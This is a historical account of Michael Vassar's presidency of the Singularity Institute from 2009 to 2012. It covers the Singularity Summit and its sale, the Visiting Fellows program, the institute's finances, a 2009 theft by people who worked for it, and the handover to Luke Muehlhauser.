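# Michael Vassar's presidency of the Singularity Institute, 2009 to 2012

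## The institute Vassar took over, and the growth of the Singularity Summit

Michael Vassar was president of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence from February 2009 until around the start of 2012. The institute was a small nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area that worked on the dangers of very capable AI. It changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. Its most visible activity under Vassar was the Singularity Summit, an annual public conference on the future of AI and related technology. "Singularity" here means the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and technical change becomes too fast for people to follow.

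Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded the institute in July 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original purpose, as stated on its tax return, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the Timelines site. The institute used "Friendly AI" to mean a very capable AI whose goals are reliably good for people. In 2001 it started work on a programming language, Flare, to help build one, but it cancelled Flare in 2003. Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to believe that a superintelligent machine would not necessarily follow human morality, which would make it dangerous to build one before somebody had worked out how to give it the right goals. By 2007 the institute's official purpose was to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" AI and to foster a community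 of researchers around the problem.

Much of what Vassar inherited dates from Tyler Emerson's five years as executive director, which began in March 2004. Under Emerson the institute moved from Atlanta to the Bay Area and found its main patron, the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. Thiel matched $100,000 in donations in the winter of 2005 to 2006 and joined the board of advisors in February 2006. The first Summit followed that May. The institute depended on very few donors. Brandon Reinhart, a prospective donor with no ties to the institute, went through its Forms 990, the yearly public tax returns of US nonprofits, for *SIAI—An Examination* (2011). He had expected a broad base of small donors but found that three men gave $323,000 between them in 2007: $125,000 from Thiel, $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell.

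In February 2009, the month Vassar announced himself as president, Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a discussion site on reasoning and AI, and seeded it with his older posts from the blog Overcoming Bias. The institute began recruiting from the site almost immediately, including for the Visiting Fellows program, which brought volunteers to the Bay Area to live and work with the staff. Vassar therefore took over an organization that already had a rich patron and a conference, and was just starting to gain its own audience.

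### Vassar's arrival and his case to the public

Vassar introduced himself on 16 February 2009 in a post on the institute's site, *Introducing Myself*. By then he had been running the institute for a few weeks. He had supported it since its founding and had played a large part in arranging the matching funds for its 2007 fundraising challenge. His background was in business, not AI research. He had a degree in biochemistry and an MBA from Drexel University, and had worked in several laboratories, at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, at the insurance firm Aon and with the Peace Corps in Kazakhstan. He was leaving SirGroovy.com, an online music-licensing firm he had founded. His earlier writing on dangerous technology was mostly about nanotechnology and included a paper with the researcher Robert Freitas on the risks of molecular manufacturing.

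The plans in the post are mostly about research, and the Summit is mentioned in only half a sentence, as a success to build on. Vassar wanted to publish more work on the potential and safety of advanced AI, hire Research Fellows to work in-house, and find outside scholars who deserved grants. His example was Shane Legg, whose "Machine Super-Intelligence" had won an academic prize from the institute's Canadian arm. Vassar also wanted to survey experts inside and outside academia on when advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be. He promised to finish software that took a person's separate guesses about future technology, showed where they contradicted one another, and helped the person settle on a consistent set of probabilities.

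The institute announced a beta version of that software, The Uncertain Future, in December 2009. Staff and visitors also gave papers that year at the European and Asia-Pacific conferences on computing and philosophy. OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI that the institute had helped fund in 2008, lost its priority after Emerson left. Its leader, Ben Goertzel, stepped down as the institute's research director in 2010.

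Vassar told Forbes that people living after the Singularity would be "as powerless as jellyfish" are today (Courtney Boyd Myers, *Machine Intelligence*, 2009). A year later, Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010* used as its headline quotation his statement that either robots would kill you and everyone you love, or you would live forever. Neither statement included an argument, but he gave one in his letter for the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011). He wrote that machines surpass people in new domains every year, and that once they surpass people at designing AI, they can repeatedly improve their own design, which could quickly lead to agents far more intelligent than any human. If those agents have stable and beneficial goals, the result could be unprecedented well-being. The institute existed because nobody could take such goals for granted.

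He was also willing to argue with critics at length. In 2009 he wrote to the blog Weird Things, whose author, Greg, had mocked the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that people would merge with machines by 2045. Greg thought this would take tens or hundreds of billions of dollars of research. Vassar agreed, but said the money would be spent anyway. He supposed that half of the world's research spending over the next 36 years would go to fields such as biotechnology and computer science, and that a tenth of that half would be relevant, for a total of nearly a trillion dollars. That total implies world research spending of about $550 billion a year. Greg answered that most laboratories in relevant fields have other priorities, so money spent there is not necessarily spent on the particular goal. That seems right, and it leaves a gap in Vassar's estimate, though the exchange was more about Kurzweil's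 timetable than the danger from AI. The Singularity had little standing among computer scientists then. A Berkeley doctoral student told Myers that no one he worked with had ever mentioned it.

### The Summit from 2006 to 2012

The institute started the Summit with Kurzweil and Thiel, and ran it three times before Vassar arrived. The first two were free. Paid registration and sponsorship began in 2008, so the decision to make the event pay for itself was also Emerson's. The table combines the dates from the Timelines site, Reinhart's notes on the early years, press reports, and the program income (fees for services, not donations) in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a digest of the Forms 990 from 2010 onward. The venue for the last year comes from MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012).

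| Year | Dates and place | Tickets and attendance | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 13 May, Stanford University | Free | – |
| 2007 | 8–9 September, San Francisco | Free | Cost $101,577 |
| 2008 | 25 October, San Jose | First paid registration | – |
| 2009 | 3–4 October, 92nd Street Y, New York | $498 for the weekend; more than 800 people | – |
| 2010 | 14–15 August, San Francisco | Reportedly the largest so far | Program income $158,891 |
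| 2011 | 15–16 October, New York | – | Program income $282,134 |
| 2012 | 13–14 October, Nob Hill Masonic Auditorium, San Francisco | – | Program income $295,086 |

The most obvious change under Vassar was the Summit's move to New York in 2009. He was then dividing his time between Manhattan and Silicon Valley, and since 2006 he had been gathering a local circle of people interested in the institute's ideas, so the two seem connected. He was also close to the practical work, and was the contact named in the institute's July press release (Singularity Institute, 2009). The event was bigger than the one in San Jose, with over 30 talks and panels, and it drew people with money, including two hedge-fund managers who told Myers they had flown in from London because the Singularity mattered to their long-term investments. Vassar told Weird Things that attendees would get 20% off their ticket for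 each non-student they referred, with a free ticket for five referrals, and that the talks would be free online within months. By August 2011 the institute said it drew about 1,000 attendees a year.

Amy Willey organized the Summit from 2010. She had joined the institute as an intern in September 2009. That December she became chief compliance officer, partly because she had uncovered a theft from the institute, and in April 2010 she became chief operating officer. She was executive producer of the last three Summits, including the one in 2012, after Vassar had left. In MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), his successor, Luke Muehlhauser, named her and Vassar as the two people chiefly responsible for what the event had become.

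The institute believed that the Summit first made money in her first year in charge, but the evidence is limited. Reinhart reported a surplus for 2010, but he wrote before he had that year's Form 990, and his earlier draft, *SIAI Fundraising*, described the event as "nearly breaking even". Institute staff told Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that it was slightly revenue-positive, according to his interview notes (Karnofsky 2011). In August 2011 the Strategic Plan still described it as only "beginning to yield a profit". These accounts are consistent with a small surplus, but its size depends on whether staff time is counted. The chief operating officer, whose salary was around $50,000, worked on the Summit part of the time, and the president gave it time as well. Reinhart concluded that the event's benefits came "at no cost to other programs", but that would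 be true only if the staff could not have spent this time on other work.

### Did the budget nearly double?

Muehlhauser also credited Vassar with nearly doubling the institute's budget between 2009 and 2011. The filings show that spending nearly doubled over that period, but income did not.

Income first. Willey told Karnofsky that gross receipts for 2009 were $631,794. ProPublica has revenue of $914,898 for 2010 and $946,356 for 2011. From 2009 to 2011 that is a rise of about 50%, which is good growth for a charity but a long way from double. (Gross receipts can be somewhat higher than revenue, since they count money before certain costs come off, so the real rise may have been a little steeper.)

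The institute spent $644,669 in 2010 and $955,744 in 2011. ProPublica extracts no figures for 2009, but a rough estimate is possible. The institute reported a theft of $118,803 that year, and Reinhart noted in a draft that the loss seemed to have used up the year's surplus. If the surplus before the theft was about the size of the theft, the institute spent about $513,000 in 2009 and 1.86 times that in 2011. "Budget" usually means planned spending, so Muehlhauser's phrase is fair.

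Donations rose to $756,002 in 2010 and then fell to $664,211 in 2011, while program income rose by $123,000. All of the revenue growth in Vassar's last year therefore came from program income, which made up 30% of total revenue, up from 17% the year before. Most of that income surely came from the Summit. Reinhart found that the Summit accounted for all program revenue in the filings he read, and program income dropped to $1,203 in 2013, after the sale of the Summit. Some of the 2011 program income may have come from the two rationality training camps the institute ran that summer.

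Revenue rose past $900,000, but not all of that was available for research, because conference fees mostly go toward paying for the conference. The institute ended 2011 with a deficit of $9,388. It also still relied on Thiel. In February 2011, the staff told Karnofsky that the past year's income was $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from Thiel.

### The Summit and the institute's mission

If the Summit made little money from year to year, the case for it depends on what it did for AI safety. Joshua Fox, a research associate of the institute, praised the sale of the Summit when it became public in December 2012. He said the Summit "was always off-topic" for the institute and had more in common with the buyer, Singularity University, a company-backed organization that taught business and government leaders.

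Fox had a point about the program. Razib Khan's *Singularity Summit 2009*, written for Discover, covers the New York event almost talk by talk. Its thirty items include quantum computing, DNA as a building material, self-driving cars, long-lived flies and a panel of venture capitalists. Four of the thirty were talks by the institute's own people, two by the researcher Anna Salamon and one each by Yudkowsky and Goertzel. Khan enjoyed much of the event but said he went mainly to socialize, as did many others, judging by the crowd in the coffee room.

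Salamon gave the opening talk, and her argument reached the press mostly intact. Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* relayed her claim that an AI with goals different from ours would compete with us for resources and win, and that making its goals match ours needs more care than nuclear weapons do. The reporter followed this with a joke about surviving by letting a robot overlord win at beer pong. Such publicity spreads an idea but does little to make it respectable, and the institute lacked respectability.

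The philosopher David Chalmers spoke at the 2009 summit on "Simulation and the Singularity". In Khan's account, he cheerfully admitted to being an outsider and played around with the believers' assumptions. He went on to write two papers on the singularity, which Muehlhauser thought introduced the subject to mainstream philosophers. Muehlhauser credited Vassar with building the relationship. The institute had trouble getting academics to notice it, so having a serious philosopher write about AI risk helped it a great deal, and it is hard to think of another use of a few days of staff time that would have had the same effect. The Strategic Plan named only two other speakers whose later work bore on the institute's mission, Steve Omohundro and James Miller, although the conference had filled dozens of speaking slots.

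In June 2010 Karnofsky wrote, in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), that he had talked with Vassar, took the risks of AI seriously and would attend that summer's event, but did not see the institute as a strong opportunity for donors. The following February he told the staff that many impressive people were loosely connected with the institute, for example as Summit speakers, but few explicitly endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out. Chalmers does not answer this complaint. The staff replied by naming Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Thiel had backed the institute before the first Summit. The staff said Tallinn had come round after spending several days in the Bay Area looking for someone who could refute the institute's ideas, and they did not mention the conference as a reason.

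So Fox was right about the contents but perhaps judged the effects too quickly. The Summit could get capable outsiders to think about the subject for an afternoon, and occasionally one kept thinking about it afterward. It did much less to persuade them that this institute was the right one to fund.

### The sale to Singularity University

Singularity University approached the institute about buying the Summit in late 2011, as Muehlhauser was taking over from Vassar. Singularity University (2012) announced the deal on 6 December 2012, and it closed that month. The sale included the conference, the Singularity Institute name and the singularity.org web address, so the institute had to rename itself. The institute was to co-produce the Summit in some of the following years. Kurzweil, who had helped to start the Summit and had sat on the institute's board in 2009, was a co-founder and the chancellor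 of Singularity University.

Neither side's announcement gave a price. The best clue is the "sales of assets" line in ProPublica's digest, which is zero for 2010 and 2011 and $332,324 for 2012. The deal closed in December 2012, so that is probably the Summit money or a first payment of it. The line shows another $365,806 for 2013, which would bring the price to almost $700,000 if it also came from the Summit, but it may have come from other sales. The institute must have been selling other things by 2014, when the line shows a loss of $129,329 that can hardly have come from a conference sold two years earlier. Even $332,324 is more than the Summit's program income in any year from 2010 to 2012, and it must be many times any surplus the event ever produced.

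Most of the money from the sale went into a separate fund for a team of Friendly AI researchers rather than into daily operations, Muehlhauser explained in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). He wrote that the institute had spent twelve years mostly building a movement, through the Summit, LessWrong and other projects, and now had enough supporters to turn to research. Vassar had put research at the center of his plans in February 2009, and the conference, which he mentioned only in passing, later helped pay for it. Singularity University planned an expanded Summit organized around its own courses, from biotechnology to design, and did not continue the original event.

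## The Visiting Fellows program, 2009 to 2011

Vassar and the researchers Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman launched the Visiting Fellows program in his first months as president. It was meant to find people who would stay longer than the Summit's one weekend a year and do some of the institute's work. Most of them came from LessWrong. The institute had already started taking summer interns in 2008, according to Timelines.

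The first call for volunteers appeared on LessWrong in the spring of 2009, when the institute was still finding out who was interested. A summer project was likely but not certain. Applicants had to be capable, rational and keen to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The institute mostly wanted older, accomplished people, but it offered special consideration to promising young ones. Salamon screened the applicants' emails.

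Fifteen people came that summer and worked together in a big house in Santa Clara. At the start of December, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (Salamon, 2009) announced that the program would now take people all year round. To apply, people emailed Salamon to explain why they were interested and what they could do, with some evidence. Reading one more application took her very little effort, and she was worried about losing good people to shyness. She wrote that more than one brilliant person had never got in touch for fear of not being good enough.

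Stays ran from a week to three months. The institute paid for room, board and, where needed, airfare, but offered no stipend. This kept the program cheap but limited who could attend. One reader of the call pointed out that a month without pay is hard for somebody with a job, and the older, accomplished people the institute said it wanted were the most likely to have jobs.

Salamon managed the program into 2010 while learning management from beginners' books, and Jasen Murray ran it after her. The fellows were due to leave the Santa Clara house at the end of November 2010 for a larger, more permanent place in Berkeley. The move was slow, and when a LessWrong user asked in *Where in the world is the SIAI house?* whether he could visit in January 2011, he learned that the program was in temporary quarters.

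### One fellow's account

In the spring of 2010 Kaj Sotala, a fellow writing as xuenay, interviewed his housemate Mike Blume in *Travel diary, days 38-47*. Blume had come for the first summer and stayed. He had been a doctoral student in particle physics at the University of California, Santa Barbara. He found Yudkowsky's essays through links on Reddit, gave up Christianity partly because of them, and became one of the more highly ranked writers on LessWrong. When Salamon passed through Santa Barbara, she proposed a meetup. The next day she told him that with billions of lives at stake, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the outcome was like saving millions of people for certain. Blume asked his department for a leave of absence and moved to Santa Clara.

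The multiplication is correct, but it depends on a single volunteer having a chance as large as one in a thousand, and Blume gave no reason to think the chance was that large. The argument was evidently still persuasive.

Blume's work at the house shows how loosely the program ran. He helped with the mathematical modeling for two other people's economics paper, and concluded that others were much more productive at writing papers than he was. He then set up an internal copy of LessWrong for discussing projects and a private network for people working elsewhere. When he arrived, the house had one car, which only Salamon could drive, so at 24 he got his driver's license. By the time of the interview, he was handing the computers over to another volunteer, Louie Helm, and interning at a startup run by Rolf Nelson, a supporter who was helping him become more productive. He hoped to find a steady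 programming job and use the salary to feed and house two or three full-time interns.

Sotala said fellows were basically free to do whatever they wanted, which he found difficult at first but later came to prefer. Vassar compared the house to a university. Blume thought the comparison was fair, and said one of the program's main goals was to "seed that community" of capable people who would go on working on the problem.

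### What the fellows produced

The most complete product was The Uncertain Future, the forecasting software that Vassar had promised when he took over. The institute began it in 2008, and fellows continued the work. One fellow, a Swedish software developer who gave up five weeks of his vacation in 2009, worked on both the software and the Summit website. In her December call for new fellows, Salamon also included editing and publicizing the Uncertain Future site among the possible projects. The institute released the code as open source in February 2011.

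The same developer worked on papers with Shulman and another participant, Nick Tarleton, in the year that staff and visitors spoke at the European and Asia-Pacific conferences on computing and philosophy. Shulman was the most productive writer in the group. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser listed three of the papers Shulman had written as a volunteer: "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions", one on what a "software-limited" singularity would imply, and one on the basic drives of AI systems and the risk of catastrophe. But Shulman was one of the program's founders and would probably have written papers without it.

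The papers that the institute proposed to donors in 2010 are a better test, since it expected fellows to do part of the work. One on the coherence of human goals appeared at that year's conference on artificial general intelligence, and one on the economics of software minds appeared at the European computing and philosophy conference, though not in a journal. But a conference that accepted a paper on containing a superintelligent machine was then cancelled, and an outside author who had agreed to write about philanthropy and AI risk never delivered. One of the researchers involved admitted in 2011 that the institute had been too optimistic about finding skilled people to work on these papers, through the fellows program or otherwise.

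Short stays must have been part of the trouble. An academic paper can easily take more than three months to write, even before revisions. One unpaid fellow who came for a month around the 2010 Summit taught someone to program in C, worked on a grant application to the National Science Foundation, proofread others' writing and helped prepare the conference. He also left a rough draft on what Goodhart's law means for AI. The law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control. This was a respectable month's work, but someone had to take responsibility for the draft after he left.

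Some of the fellows' help never led to a publication under their own names. In the spring of 2010, Yudkowsky was stuck on his book about rationality and found that he wrote faster with somebody watching and commenting. He asked Sotala to sit with him, and on the first day he broke his own record for words written.

### The GiveWell interview

The best figures on cost come from the February 2011 conversation between Karnofsky and the institute's staff, chiefly Murray. The program cost about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year. The institute's four full-time salaries came to $226,000, so the program was one of its biggest expenses.

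The notes are inconsistent about stipends. According to one sentence, every fellow received room, board and $1,500 a month. A later passage limits the $1,500 to Murray and two researchers, Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk, with only room and board for the others. The second version is more likely to be right, because it fits the terms Salamon had advertised and because ten stipends of $1,500 would have used up the whole $15,000, leaving nothing for rent.

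The staff also told Karnofsky that the program had "almost paid for itself" in donations. At the 2011 rate of spending, fellows and the people they brought in would have had to give nearly $180,000 a year, almost a quarter of the institute's total donations in 2010. The house may have been cheaper to run earlier, and some fellows did intend to give money. But the notes don't include donors' names or amounts, and nobody can tell how many of those donors would have given anyway, so the claim is best treated as the staff's impression.

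At the time of the interview, the fellows were trying to model what it would mean for an AI to be friendly. They were also thinking about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations, and what it implies about humanity's chances of spreading to other stars. Murray commented on the notes that the fellows had also been working on ways to increase human intelligence and on updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it made its observations. Vassar was busy with a proposed panel of experts, the Persistent Problems Group.

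Donors instead remembered that the staff had said they had no immediate plans for more money. At the end of the year, Louie Helm (2011) asked LessWrong readers for donations in *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*. One reader responded by recommending the interview to anyone thinking of donating, and called the answer about new funding a bad sign. Muehlhauser replied that Murray's answers "did not well-represent" the institute's positions, and that it had since published a strategic plan.

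Helm, by then the institute's director of development, went much further and wrote that it was a "complete lie" to call this an interview with the institute. He compared it to asking a random boy scout about the finances of the Boy Scouts. According to Helm, Karnofsky had himself picked Murray, and no leader of the institute had seen the notes before they came out.

Karnofsky answered that he had asked Vassar whom to meet, and Vassar had sent him to Murray. Murray then asked him to show the notes to Vassar and Willey, the chief operating officer, and he used the corrections both sent. Helm thanked him and said he had not known any of this. Helm's complaint was therefore mistaken, and Karnofsky continued to call the conversation an interview with the institute's representatives (Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*). Muehlhauser's milder objection is harder to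 dismiss, since checking notes for errors does not mean endorsing every answer in them. But Vassar chose Murray as the spokesman and had the chance to correct him, so if Murray gave a poor account of the institute's plans, Vassar was partly responsible.

### What the program was for

Two people who had been close to the program disagreed about its purpose in a comment thread in May 2012. One said it was mostly meant to expose people to the institute's ideas and sort them into useful roles, including those of the existing managers. According to this commenter, everybody knew that some people could do the managers' jobs better and hoped to persuade one of those people to take over.

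The other had never heard of such a purpose and suspected the first of imagining it afterward, because the institute had ended up with new management. He pointed to the scoring system the program introduced around spring 2010, which gave fellows points for their projects. They earned points for conference papers and for karma, the votes that LessWrong readers give to posts and comments. They could earn a few for cleaning the house or giving people rides, but none for other administrative work, for improving how the institute ran or for rising into management. When he offered to help run the organization, he was told that he was "too competent" for that and should start another business.

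The earlier documents give each of them some support. Salamon's December 2009 list of desirable traits puts management experience first, ahead of brilliance at mathematics, and her call invited fellows to think about their long-term paths in life. She was clearly hoping for managers, although she did not mention replacing anyone. But the points system, which showed what the people in charge wanted done that week, rewarded writing. Most likely, some of the staff hoped to find their own replacements but never organized the program around that hope. Murray, who ran the program, told Karnofsky that it had served many purposes and was mostly a way of getting interesting people to spend a few months with the institute.

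### The Boot Camp and CFAR

Murray told Karnofsky that the program in its current form would end in March 2011. A Rationality Boot Camp was to replace it from the first week of June to mid-August. The institute ran the camp for ten weeks that summer and also held a one-week Minicamp. The name "Visiting Fellow" briefly outlasted the program, as Muehlhauser, who arrived in April 2011, used it for his initial unpaid period. Murray resigned at the end of the summer to pursue a business opportunity related to making people more effective.

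The camps moved the emphasis from working on AI risk to training people to think. The interest in training was there from the start, as the spring 2009 call had suggested that volunteers might build and test rationality courses. Around the end of 2011, Muehlhauser explained the reasoning behind it. Nobody can run a trial "intelligence explosion", the rapid self-improvement that the institute feared, so people would have to get the answer right by argument, and ordinary human biases make that unlikely.

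He also said many people did not see the connection. The institute had therefore decided to move most of its rationality work into a separate organization, so that donors could support either cause without the other. Yudkowsky was helping to set it up and planned to go back to AI full-time once it was running. The staff called it "Rationality Org" until May 2012, when the institute announced its name, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR).

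### The Bay Area community

Muehlhauser later credited the program with creating the Bay Area community around the institute's ideas. The evidence is strongest for the institute's own staff. Helm looked after the house's computers in 2010 and became director of development in September 2011. He also persuaded Muehlhauser, over Skype, to apply. Muehlhauser was living in Los Angeles at the time and thought he was not special enough even for an unpaid place. Within nine months of first making contact, he was executive director. The institute hired Shulman as a researcher at about the same time as Helm. Most of the people running the institute after Vassar had therefore first worked for it as volunteers.

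"Created" is too strong a word for the program's effect on the wider community. These people had already gathered online at LessWrong, whose readers were organizing their own meetups in 2009. Blume was a regular there before he met Salamon. Not everyone stayed, either. The Swedish developer had a job to go back to, and the fellow who drafted the Goodhart paper came for only a month. Nobody seems to have counted how many fellows settled in the area. The program added a house, free meals and a reason to move, which were probably decisive for someone like Blume, who gave up a doctorate and was still there a year later.

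## The 2009 theft and the change of management

In November 2009, Amy Willey found that money was missing from the institute's accounts. The claim that she found it is her own, made to Timelines in 2022, but it fits her promotion from intern to chief compliance officer in December 2009.

### The loss and the court case

A local newspaper's police log, quoted by Timelines, lists an arrest dated 10 December on charges of embezzlement, larceny and conspiracy over a loss of $51,000. Vassar emailed supporters the same month. According to one recipient's later summary on LessWrong, he said the institute had trusted this person, who took advantage of that trust. He also said that pending legal action limited what he could say, but that anyone with questions could write to him.

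The institute reported a loss of $118,803 on its Form 990 for 2009 and blamed a contractor. The loss equaled 19% of the year's gross receipts and 22% of the budget, which Karnofsky gave as $541,080. The institute had about $170,000 in net assets at the end of 2009, calculated from the 2010 figures in ProPublica, so the theft had probably taken two-fifths of what it would otherwise have had.

Many LessWrong readers first heard of the theft in the spring of 2011 from *SIAI—An Examination*, for which Reinhart had gone through the institute's tax returns. It covered the theft in two sentences, after a pair of filing errors. Readers wanted to know what had happened and whether it could happen again. A commenter with some inside knowledge answered that the institute had pressed criminal charges instead of suing, to deter other insiders from stealing. One reader called it "totally embarrassing"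 that an organization devoted to existential risk had fallen victim to such an ordinary risk.

Another worried that whoever can take money from a bank account might also take dangerous AI research. A reader with no ties to the institute was 95% confident that its rules for AI code were far stricter than its rules for money, and pointed to an old document on Friendly AI programmers. In any case, the institute was not building an AI in 2011.

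The court cases were still going in May 2012, when Muehlhauser wrote that the institute had won stipulated judgments for much of the money and had court dates coming up for the rest. In a stipulated judgment, the two sides agree on the terms and a judge approves them without a trial. The creditor can enforce it like any other judgment, but cannot collect money the debtor does not have. In July, Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012) reported judgments against two people for everything they had taken. The institute had so far recovered "several thousand dollars", which must be less than a tenth of the loss.

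Such judgments normally settle civil claims, so the institute had evidently sued after all. A victim can pursue both civil and criminal cases, so the judgment does not imply that the criminal case had failed, as a reader guessed in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, a LessWrong thread from May 2012. Muehlhauser did not say how the criminal case ended.

The accounts disagree about how many people were involved and whether they were contractors or employees. The Form 990 describes a theft by one contractor, and a commenter in 2011 also understood that only one contractor had access to the money. Muehlhauser wrote of two former employees. He is more likely to be right about the number, because he was running the institute when it won the judgments, and because the charges of December 2009 included conspiracy, which takes at least two people. Perhaps only one of them had access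 to the accounts. It is less clear whether they were contractors or employees, and Muehlhauser may have used "employees" loosely.

The $51,000 in the police log is probably an early figure, from a few weeks after the discovery, though it could also be the part that police tied to the one person they arrested. The tax return, the police log and Willey all point to 2009 as the year of the theft, as does Muehlhauser's reply in July 2012, although he had dated it to 2010 that May.

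### The missing controls

The contractor needed access to the accounts to do the job, but the institute made the mistake of having nobody else regularly check what went in and out. According to a commenter on Karnofsky's critique who was close to the fellows program, an accountant who served as chief financial officer had the informal task of noticing anything odd. The institute shared this accountant with two other nonprofits and still paid about $33,000 a year, but the accountant gave no warning.

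The repairs came in two rounds, one under Vassar and one under Muehlhauser.

| | November 2009 | Added under Vassar | Added under Muehlhauser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | No monthly meetings | Monthly meetings from February 2010 | A new member with business experience, December 2011 |
| Access to money | Included a contractor | President and chief operating officer only, by 2011 | – |
| Checks on accounts | Left informally to the accountant | Board members can watch accounts online and review transactions monthly | Fewer accounts; at least three staff members and an outside treasurer check them |
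| Reports | No monthly reports | Monthly financial reports from December 2010 | Work with the accountant on better bookkeeping |

Muehlhauser credited Willey with most of the first round of changes. She built what he called a "real" board, with officers, and started the monthly reports. She also began tracking what the Summit cost and helped cancel programs that achieved little for the money spent on them. The board's membership changed a great deal, and by the spring of 2011 it consisted of three major recent donors along with Vassar and Yudkowsky. The monthly reports began a full year after Willey caught the theft, which seems slow even though she was also running a conference.

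One reader suggested a further rule requiring two people to approve any transfer above $5,000 or $10,000. Neither of Muehlhauser's lists of new controls includes such a rule. The checks he described would expose a theft sooner but would not stop someone with access from making the first transfer.

### From Vassar to Muehlhauser

Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011, seventeen months after the discovery. He later wrote that he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate, because he could see the institute from the inside "and it wasn't pretty". He added that others on the staff felt the same.

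In August the Singularity Institute published its strategic plan, with Vassar's letter at the front. In earlier attempts, the people writing the plan had given up each time they saw how long it would take. The commenter close to the fellows program estimated that these attempts took 400 to 1,800 hours in all. The writers came away with a shared understanding of the institute's options that they found hard to explain to anyone else.

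Vassar's letter is mainly about AI, but he also promised a more open and effective organization, and the plan gives the details. The institute would follow the guidelines of Charity Navigator, which rates charities. That meant publishing its Forms 990 and audited accounts, adopting policies on conflicts of interest, whistleblowers and officers' pay, and increasing the number of independent board members to five. It would also list the board on its website. Employees would get job descriptions, goals with dates, and work logs that the board could read. The institute also wanted lines of credit, because payroll and rent for event spaces kept leaving it short of cash. The plan does not mention the theft, although a donor who knew about it would have asked for many of the same things.

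The institute hired Muehlhauser as a research fellow in September. In November he became executive director, a title that nobody seems to have held since Emerson left. He had no management experience and had been uneasy about taking the job. One LessWrong commenter thought hardly any established organization would have given so much authority to an untrained intern. To solve a problem, he read what experts wrote about it, consulted people who had already solved it, and did what they said. When he phoned the institute's advisors, most of them told him that nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice.

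Several of his first reforms were for donors. In January 2012 he began publishing monthly progress reports. In the first, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Progress Report, December 2011* (2012), he admitted that supporters had good reason to wonder what the staff were doing all day. Helm had finished a donor database that imported payment records automatically, and the media director, Michael Anissimov, had written personal thank-you notes to hundreds of past donors. Jesse Liptrap, a longtime donor, was training as treasurer so that someone outside the organization would monitor its finances.

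The institute also started planning the Summit earlier. It had effectively begun work on the October 2011 event that May, too late to get some of the speakers and press coverage it wanted. For the October 2012 event, ten major speakers had confirmed by the end of December 2011.

In May 2012 Muehlhauser posted a long list of improvements made since September 2011. Before then, he wrote, staff kept no work logs, managers did little managing, and almost nobody tracked what large projects cost, though Willey did for the 2011 Summit. The choice of date makes the new management look a little better than it should. Muehlhauser listed the institute as having no strategic plan before September 2011, but Vassar had signed one in August, when Muehlhauser was already there and may have contributed to it. The theft also falls in the earlier period, although controls had been tightened between the theft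 and September 2011. Muehlhauser partly corrected this impression by adding that things had been improving earlier, largely thanks to Willey.

### Karnofsky's critique

The list was a reply to Karnofsky, who explained on LessWrong on 11 May 2012 why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. Much of his post is about AI itself. He argued that software that works out an answer and shows it to a person would be safer than the Friendly AI the institute hoped for, which would act on its own goals. In the rest, he explained why he thought donors should not support the institute.

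He did not object to the institute's intentions. On the GiveWell blog in 2010, he had counted Vassar among people who think critically about how to do as much good as possible. But he now wrote that the staff and their supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, and that he saw few achievements to support this. As in his February 2011 interview, he complained that they had few impressive endorsements and had passed up chances to test themselves, for example by inventing something that would sell. They seemed to him to spend most of their time on LessWrong posts, rationality training and popular books, although their stated goal was a theory of Friendly AI.

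He said that so large a theft should not happen in so small an organization, and called it "a major failure of hiring and/or internal controls". He also wanted an authorized statement of what had happened and the status of the case, and had found none that satisfied him. He advised donors who cared about the institute's mission to hold their money back for the time being.

Muehlhauser had reviewed a draft and agreed that the complaints about the institute's past competence were generally correct. Karnofsky counted this strongly in the institute's favor, and he thought Muehlhauser and Helm were a step forward. But the new leaders had had little time to establish a record of their own, so he still preferred to judge the organization by its existing one.

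Some readers still held the theft against the institute. One wrote in the *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* thread that "the missing money and the publication record" left no reason to fund it. Donors as a group did not take Karnofsky's advice. ProPublica lists donations of $1,006,055 for 2012, about 50% more than in 2011. Some of that money surely came in before the critique appeared in May, and the critique may have discouraged people who would have given more, but the institute clearly survived it.

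### Why the basics took so long

Yudkowsky responded to Muehlhauser's list of improvements by saying that the institute could not have made them on the funding of earlier years. Muehlhauser disagreed in the comments under Karnofsky's post, saying that many of the changes had cost very little. His list of open research problems, for instance, took him 16 hours. Proper bookkeeping cost less than other things the institute had paid for, such as apartments in downtown Berkeley for the later visiting fellows. The donor database, the strategic plan, the work logs and the monitoring of funds were all standard advice from *Nonprofits for Dummies*. As far as he had heard, the institute had mostly never planned to do these things. He attributed this to "a gap in general rationality", although the institute ran rationality camps.

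Yudkowsky replied that Muehlhauser had misunderstood him. He said he had always known he could not run the institute himself. He had hoped others would run it while he worked on Friendly AI and wrote his essays on rationality, but they "didn't succeed in doing so either". Money mattered, he said, because it kept the institute alive until it found Muehlhauser and let the institute pay him to stay on before anybody knew he would become executive director.

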